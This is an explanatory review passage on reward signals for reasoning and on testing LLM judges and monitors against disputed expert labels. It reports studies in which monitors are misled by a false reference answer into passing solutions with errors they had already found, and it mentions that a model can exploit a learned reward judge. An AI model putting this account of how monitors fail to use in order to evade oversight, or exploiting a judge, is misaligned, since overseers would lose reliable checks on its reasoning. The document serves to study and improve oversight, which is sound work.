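Given these difficulties, a developer might reasonably prefer to reward right answers and leave the reasoning alone. A program that checks answers applies the same rule every time, while a process reward model is another learned judge. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects that a model can exploit such a judge and that the judge's verdicts are hard to explain, but it proposes having programs check individual steps rather than rewarding only the answer. Process rewards can also fail to help. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tried many designs on three sizes of model and two datasets, and none gave a useful learning signal.

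Uesato and colleagues found early support for outcome supervision, which trains models on final answers. On school-level word problems, models trained this way got 23.5% wrong, compared with 22.3% for models trained to imitate human-written solutions, but training them took far less human work.

Among problems answered correctly, the model trained only on final answers made a reasoning mistake in 12.4% of its solutions, compared with 3.4% for the best model, which had also learned from human-written solutions. These figures are averages over two raters, who hardly agreed.

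| Which mistakes count | Trained only on final answers | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters must flag the solution | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Average of the two raters | 12.4% | 3.4% |
| Either rater may flag it | 22.8% | 6.8% |

The best model comes out ahead in every row, so the disagreement does not change the main finding. But the raters never flagged the same solution from that model, so its remaining error rate could be anywhere from zero to about 7%. Anyone using those flags to improve the model further would first have to decide which rater to believe.

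Outcome rewards go to right answers even when the reasoning is faulty, and more training can't remove this limit. In ProcessBench's hardest set of problems, about half of the right answers had faulty reasoning. Outcome rewards also don't work for proofs and other tasks without a checkable answer.

Some developers reward both the reasoning and the result. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes a method for programming tasks that rewards good reasoning only if the final program works. A model therefore gets no reward for elegant reasoning that doesn't solve the problem. Someone still has to decide what good reasoning is, and the method gives no credit for a sound argument spoiled by a mistake in the last line.

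### Training on the disagreement itself

No published study appears to have kept each expert's verdict and trained a process reward model to predict how experts would split. Researchers have instead filtered out disputed labels, corrected them or avoided collecting them.

In the closest experiment, which used estimated labels, the Qwen team compared yes-or-no labels with "soft" ones that record the share of continuations that succeeded. The yes-or-no labels worked better once the data had been filtered. But soft labels don't measure disagreement among experts. If three of eight continuations succeed, the step itself may still be plainly right or wrong, whereas a three-to-five split among mathematicians may mean that the standard is unsettled.

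A direct test would take fairly little work, because *MedPRMBench* has published its physicians' separate annotations. Researchers could train one reward model on the final labels and another to predict each physician's verdict, then compare both models' outputs with the judgments of physicians who took no part in the project. If the second model could distinguish disputed steps from faulty ones, a developer could withhold the reward on disputed steps or send them to a specialist, and train only on steps where the experts agree.

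## Tests of LLM judges and monitors against disputed expert labels

Experts can read only a small share of the reasoning that models produce, so developers also have language models check it. An LLM judge grades another model's work, and a monitor flags faults in a reasoning trace. Researchers usually test both by comparing their verdicts with experts' labels. When experts disagree, a mismatch may come from an error by the judge or monitor, an error by the expert, or a difference in the standards they applied.

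### The highest score a judge can expect

Suppose that a share e of the experts' labels are wrong, and that a judge is right with probability a, with mistakes unrelated to the experts'. For yes-or-no labels, the judge will match a share M of them:

M = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

A perfect judge (a = 1) would match only 1 − e of the labels, or 91.7% if e is 8.3%, the rough estimate for MedPRMBench's physicians. A judge that is right 90% of the time would match 83.4%, so a developer who trusted every label would think it was wrong nearly 17% of the time instead of 10%.

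This ceiling holds only if the judge's mistakes are independent of the experts'. A judge that makes the same mistakes as the experts could score 100% against their labels while being wrong as often as they are.

A more practical standard is how well another expert would do. Two HealthBench physicians agreed on about 78% of cases, so a judge that matched one physician's verdicts 78% of the time would do as well as another physician.

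### Agreeing with the experts' average

Researchers often compare a judge with the average of several experts. Averaging cancels some of the experts' individual noise, so almost any competent grader will agree with the average better than with one expert. If r is the correlation between two experts' scores, another expert of the same quality would correlate with the average of k experts at

r / √((1 + (k − 1)r) / k)

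The table uses r = 0.40. The ideal judge always gives the score that a very large panel of these experts would average.

| Scores compared with | Another expert of the same quality | Ideal judge |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Average of two experts | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Average of ten experts | 0.59 | 0.93 |

The grades of any two experts on the ten-member panel correlate at only 0.40, but an ordinary expert's grades correlate at 0.59 with the panel's average. An LLM judge that also scored 0.59 against that average would be no better at grading than an ordinary expert.

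Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, compared LLM judges with disputed expert labels on whole responses rather than reasoning traces. Two clinically trained annotators scored 60 AI replies to people who had described their troubles on Reddit. The annotators' kappa was 0.40 on how far a reply endorsed the poster's view of events. Two LLM judges reached 0.63 and 0.65 against the annotators' average, but the researchers warn against concluding that the judges outperformed the annotators.

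If these kappas behave like correlations, averaging would raise an equally good third annotator's kappa only to about 0.48, so averaging does not explain the whole gap. But the 95% confidence interval for the annotators' kappa runs from 0.04 to 0.64, and the judges had no such lead on the other qualities. On how well a reply soothed the writer, the annotators agreed with each other at 0.80, while the judges agreed with the annotators' average at 0.67 and 0.72.

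With three or more experts, researchers can make a fairer comparison by leaving one expert out, averaging the others' grades, and checking whether the LLM judge or the omitted expert comes closer to that average. A judge that comes closer is better at predicting the panel's opinion, but its grades may still be wrong.

### Lenient and harsh judges of proofs

*QEDBench* (2026) tests judges on finished university-level proofs. Five models attempted 272 problems, and 48 experts graded the results from 0 to 1, counting 0.9 or more as a pass. Two experts graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. Seven language models then graded the same proofs. The table shows three of these seven judges.

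| Grader | Proofs passed | Share passed of those the experts failed | Share failed of those the experts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 67.7% | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% |

The two approximate figures are derived from the other columns. DeepSeek-V3's pass rate was closest to the experts', partly because its lenient and harsh verdicts offset each other, but it disagreed with the experts on about 21% of proofs, compared with about 18% for GPT-5.2 Pro. A matching pass rate is therefore weak evidence that a judge passes the right proofs.

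Whether the models graded more leniently or more harshly than the experts depended on the subject. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's average score was 0.36 above the experts'. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored proofs 0.14 and 0.15 lower than the experts did. The researchers attribute this harshness to steps left implicit in standard integrals, which specialists accept but the models penalise. A lecturer marking undergraduates might also penalise them, so some of this harshness is a different standard rather than a mistake.

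Instructions did little to change the standard GPT-5.2 Pro applied. The experts had graded by a rubric that allowed steps trivial to a specialist. When the researchers gave GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter rubric that penalised using advanced theorems without deriving them, its correlation with the experts' scores fell only from 0.69 to 0.67.

Mistakes in the experts' labels probably don't explain the judges' leniency. If 5% of the final pass-or-fail labels were wrong at random, a perfect judge would appear to pass about 11% of the proofs that the experts failed, far below 38%. But the difference between GPT-5.2 Pro's 38.0% and DeepSeek-V3's 39.6% is only about seven proofs, so a few changed labels could reverse it.

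### Juries of models

*Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether several models find faulty steps better than one. Most of its labels came from *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which had three leading models write step-by-step solutions to recent olympiad problems and kept 200 of the solutions. The models wrote these as exam answers, so they are closer to polished proofs than to raw traces.

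The 52 annotators, 35 of them with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, worked from the official solutions. Each solution went through one round of grading, which took 90 minutes on average, and three rounds of review to resolve disagreements. A step counted as wrong if it depended on an earlier mistake, even if its own logic was valid. Under this rule, 780 of the 1,860 steps were wrong.

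The labels are a carefully made reference standard, but they were settled through repeated review and adjudication, so they don't show how often two annotators would have agreed independently. Pandit and colleagues also let the annotators use language models as aids, which could have brought some labels closer to the verdicts of the models tested later.

In Wang's system, each juror is a language model that lists the faults it finds in a solution and the steps where they occur. The jurors then debate their lists, moderated by another language model that is given the discussion but not the solution. The score is balanced F1, defined here as the harmonic mean of the share of faulty steps flagged and the share of sound steps not flagged.

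| Who judged the steps | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|
| One run of gpt-oss-120b, an openly available model | 67.3 to 69.3 |
| Majority vote of three runs | 67.4 |
| Every step that any of the three runs flagged | 80.2 |
| Three runs after a moderated debate | 82.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 73.7 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 83.9 |

Voting did not help because the jurors, though all runs of the same model, seldom flagged the same steps. Each found between 52% and 55% of the faulty steps, but together they found 74%. Most of the jury's gain came from pooling these findings, and the debate added about two points. The variation between runs resembles occasion noise in people. It also suggests that human labelling projects that keep only majority labels risk losing errors that a single careful expert noticed.

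The debating jury's and GPT-5.4's scores are too close to rank. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.4's score is about three points either way, not counting any mistakes in the labels. If 10% of the step labels were wrong at random, a perfect judge would score about 89. A score of 84 could therefore mean that GPT-5.4 misses many errors or that it is approaching the limit of what these labels can measure.

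The jury scored 61.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.4 on the longer traces that He and colleagues' graders labelled. Long traces are harder both for models to check and for people to label, and it is unclear from the scores how much each difficulty affected the results.

Wang and colleagues also ran a test that needs no expert labels. Another jury flagged 877 of a model's solutions to competition problems with known answers, and the same model tried those problems again. It got 71.2% right when told only which steps were faulty, and 76.2% when also given the jury's explanations and severity ratings. The extra information evidently helped, but the test counts only correct answers, so it cannot show that every explanation was accurate.

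### Monitors with and without the answer

In their physics study, Yeadon and colleagues tested whether knowing the right answer helps a monitor check reasoning. Eight models, from Qwen3-32B to Claude Fable 5, applied the physicists' strict rule to the 237 numbered solutions. They marked whether each solution contained an error and, if so, the first step with one.

The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty solutions flagged and the share of sound ones passed. Random guessing gives 0.5. Exact localisation is the share of the 107 faulty solutions for which the monitor flagged an error and named the right step.

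| What the monitor received | Balanced accuracy | Exact localisation |
|---|---|---|
| The question and solution only | 0.637 | 0.261 |
| The reference answer as well, described as unverified | 0.712 | 0.291 |
| The reference answer as well, described as correct | 0.796 | 0.379 |
| Its own first verdict, then the correct answer | 0.783 | 0.418 |

Monitors seem to do much better when given the correct answer. But a program that flagged every solution with a wrong final answer, without reading the working, would score 0.888 for balanced accuracy, even though it would miss every faulty argument that reaches the right answer.

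Yeadon and colleagues therefore separated the faulty solutions by their final answers. Monitors who knew the correct answer flagged 29.9 percentage points more of the 83 solutions with a wrong answer. For the 24 solutions with a right answer but a false step, the change was −8.3 points (95% confidence interval −19.6 to 3.0). There was no evidence that knowing the answer helped monitors catch these solutions, even though their instructions warned that a right answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning.

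The same pattern appeared when monitors judged solutions before they were shown the correct answer. Of the solutions they had initially passed, they then flagged 93.8% of those with a wrong answer, but only 18.0% of those with a right answer and a false step.

### The swapped-answer test

Solutions with wrong answers may differ from those with right answers in other ways, so the researchers also kept each solution the same and changed only the answer they described as correct. They used seven of the monitors, leaving out Kimi K3 because they could not set it to give nearly the same verdicts on repeated runs.

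Researchers gave the monitors 82 solutions with wrong answers and told them the answers were correct. The share of solutions flagged was 65.9 percentage points lower than when the monitors had the true answers, and 38.9 points lower than when they had no answer.

Some monitors passed solutions whose errors they had already located. In 177 cases, a monitor had identified the exact faulty step without seeing any answer. It passed the solution in 98 of these cases when given the false answer that matched the solution, but in only 2 when given the true answer.

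The researchers then reversed the test with 50 sound solutions, presenting another model's wrong answer as correct. Flagging rose by 0.580. In 82.9% of the newly flagged cases, the monitor flagged an intermediate step rather than the conclusion. It had apparently searched for a mistake to explain the mismatch and chosen a step that is sound by the physicists' standard.

Wrong reference answers misled stronger monitors too. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83% of the wrong-answer solutions when it had no reference answer, but only 19% when told that the solutions' answers were correct. When the researchers vetted the questions, they also found wrong reference answers that no one had planted.

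These results depend little on the disputed labels. The first swap requires only that the final answer be wrong, and the physicists and the AI models almost always agreed on whether it was. In the second swap, some supposedly sound solutions may contain errors that everyone missed, but only the answer changed, so it must have caused the extra flags.

Human graders could respond to the answer in the same way. Many labelling projects show annotators the answer. Running a version of this test with people would show how much of their agreement on reasoning comes from knowing it. Researchers would need to debrief the participants afterwards and keep the labels out of any training data.

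### The labels for the 24 solutions

The labels behind the finding about right answers with false steps are much weaker, because the lead author had to settle 16 of the 24 and could have been wrong about some. While settling disputes, the author also accidentally consulted Claude Fable 5, which later served as one of the monitors, about roughly three solutions. Leaving that model out did not change the main results.

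We can roughly estimate how much wrong labels would matter by assuming that some of the 24 solutions are sound and that the monitors flagged them at the same rate as other sound solutions.

| Solutions wrongly labelled as faulty | Real errors flagged without the answer | Real errors flagged with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 44% |
| 6 of 24 | 58% | 50% |
| 12 of 24 | 70% | 63% |

The monitors' detection rate depends heavily on the labels, but the answer does not help in any row. That conclusion would hold even if half of the labels were wrong in this way, though 24 solutions are too few to establish that the answer does harm.

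Of the 24 errors, 22 were not load-bearing, meaning the answer did not depend on them. A monitor that missed these broke the study's rule, but that might not matter to a reader who wanted to know whether the answer was well supported.

The more worrying failure is an acceptable answer that rests on an unsound argument, but the study contains only two examples. On average, 88% of the monitors flagged them when they did not have the answer, and 56% did when they had it. Two solutions are too few to show whether that drop is typical. A developer who wants to rely on monitors to catch this failure would need a much larger set of such solutions, each judged independently by several experts.

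### Rankings and small differences

Random errors in yes-or-no labels weaken a reward model's training signal, and they also shrink the measured differences in accuracy between judges. If a fraction e of the labels is wrong, each difference shrinks to 1 − 2e times its true size, so with 10% of labels wrong, a 20-point lead would appear as 16 points. The expected order of the judges stays the same, but the measured order can change by chance when the lead is small. It can also change if one judge shares the experts' mistakes more than another does.

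An automatic grader's averages over many items are more dependable than its single verdicts. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, had experts and an automatic grader based on Gemini 2.5 Pro score 14 models' olympiad proofs. The two sets of model averages correlated at 0.96 on 30 easier problems and 0.93 on 30 harder ones. In a separate test on single proofs, the best model chose the experts' category only 54.0% of the time. The four categories were roughly equal in size, so guessing would give about 25%.

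Averaging is one reason for the contrast. Another is that the automatic grader had reference solutions and marking guidelines, which the models in the single-proof test did not get. The 14 models were also easy to rank, because their expert scores on the easier problems ranged from 11.9% to 89.0%. Across 170 internal systems, the correlation on the harder problems was 0.87.

Localisation scores are much less reliable. Two annotators in the physics pilot disagreed about the first faulty step more than half the time, so even a monitor as good as a physicist would often choose a different step from the official label. On the full set, the monitors' exact localisation was 0.261 without the answer and 0.379 with it. On the 19 solutions where the physicists, the AI models and the final standard had all chosen the same step, it was 0.382 and 0.632. These 19 errors were probably clearer than most,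 so the higher scores may not apply to the others.

The four conditions ranked in the same order on both sets, which supports the broad finding that giving monitors the answer improves localisation. The smaller gaps are less secure. Exact localisation was 0.379 when monitors had the answer from the start and 0.418 when they received it after their first verdict. That difference is about four solutions per monitor, and the lead author had settled many more labels than that.

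The grading rule can also count a reasonable flag as wrong. On faulty solutions, the share of verdicts that put the flag after the official first error rose from 21% to 35% when monitors had the answer. Some of these flags may have identified the mistake that determined the final answer, and a rule based on that mistake rather than the first one would count them as correct.

Better labels can only help while models write out their reasoning for graders to read. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists text-based reasoning among the properties that make current oversight work but may not last as systems develop.
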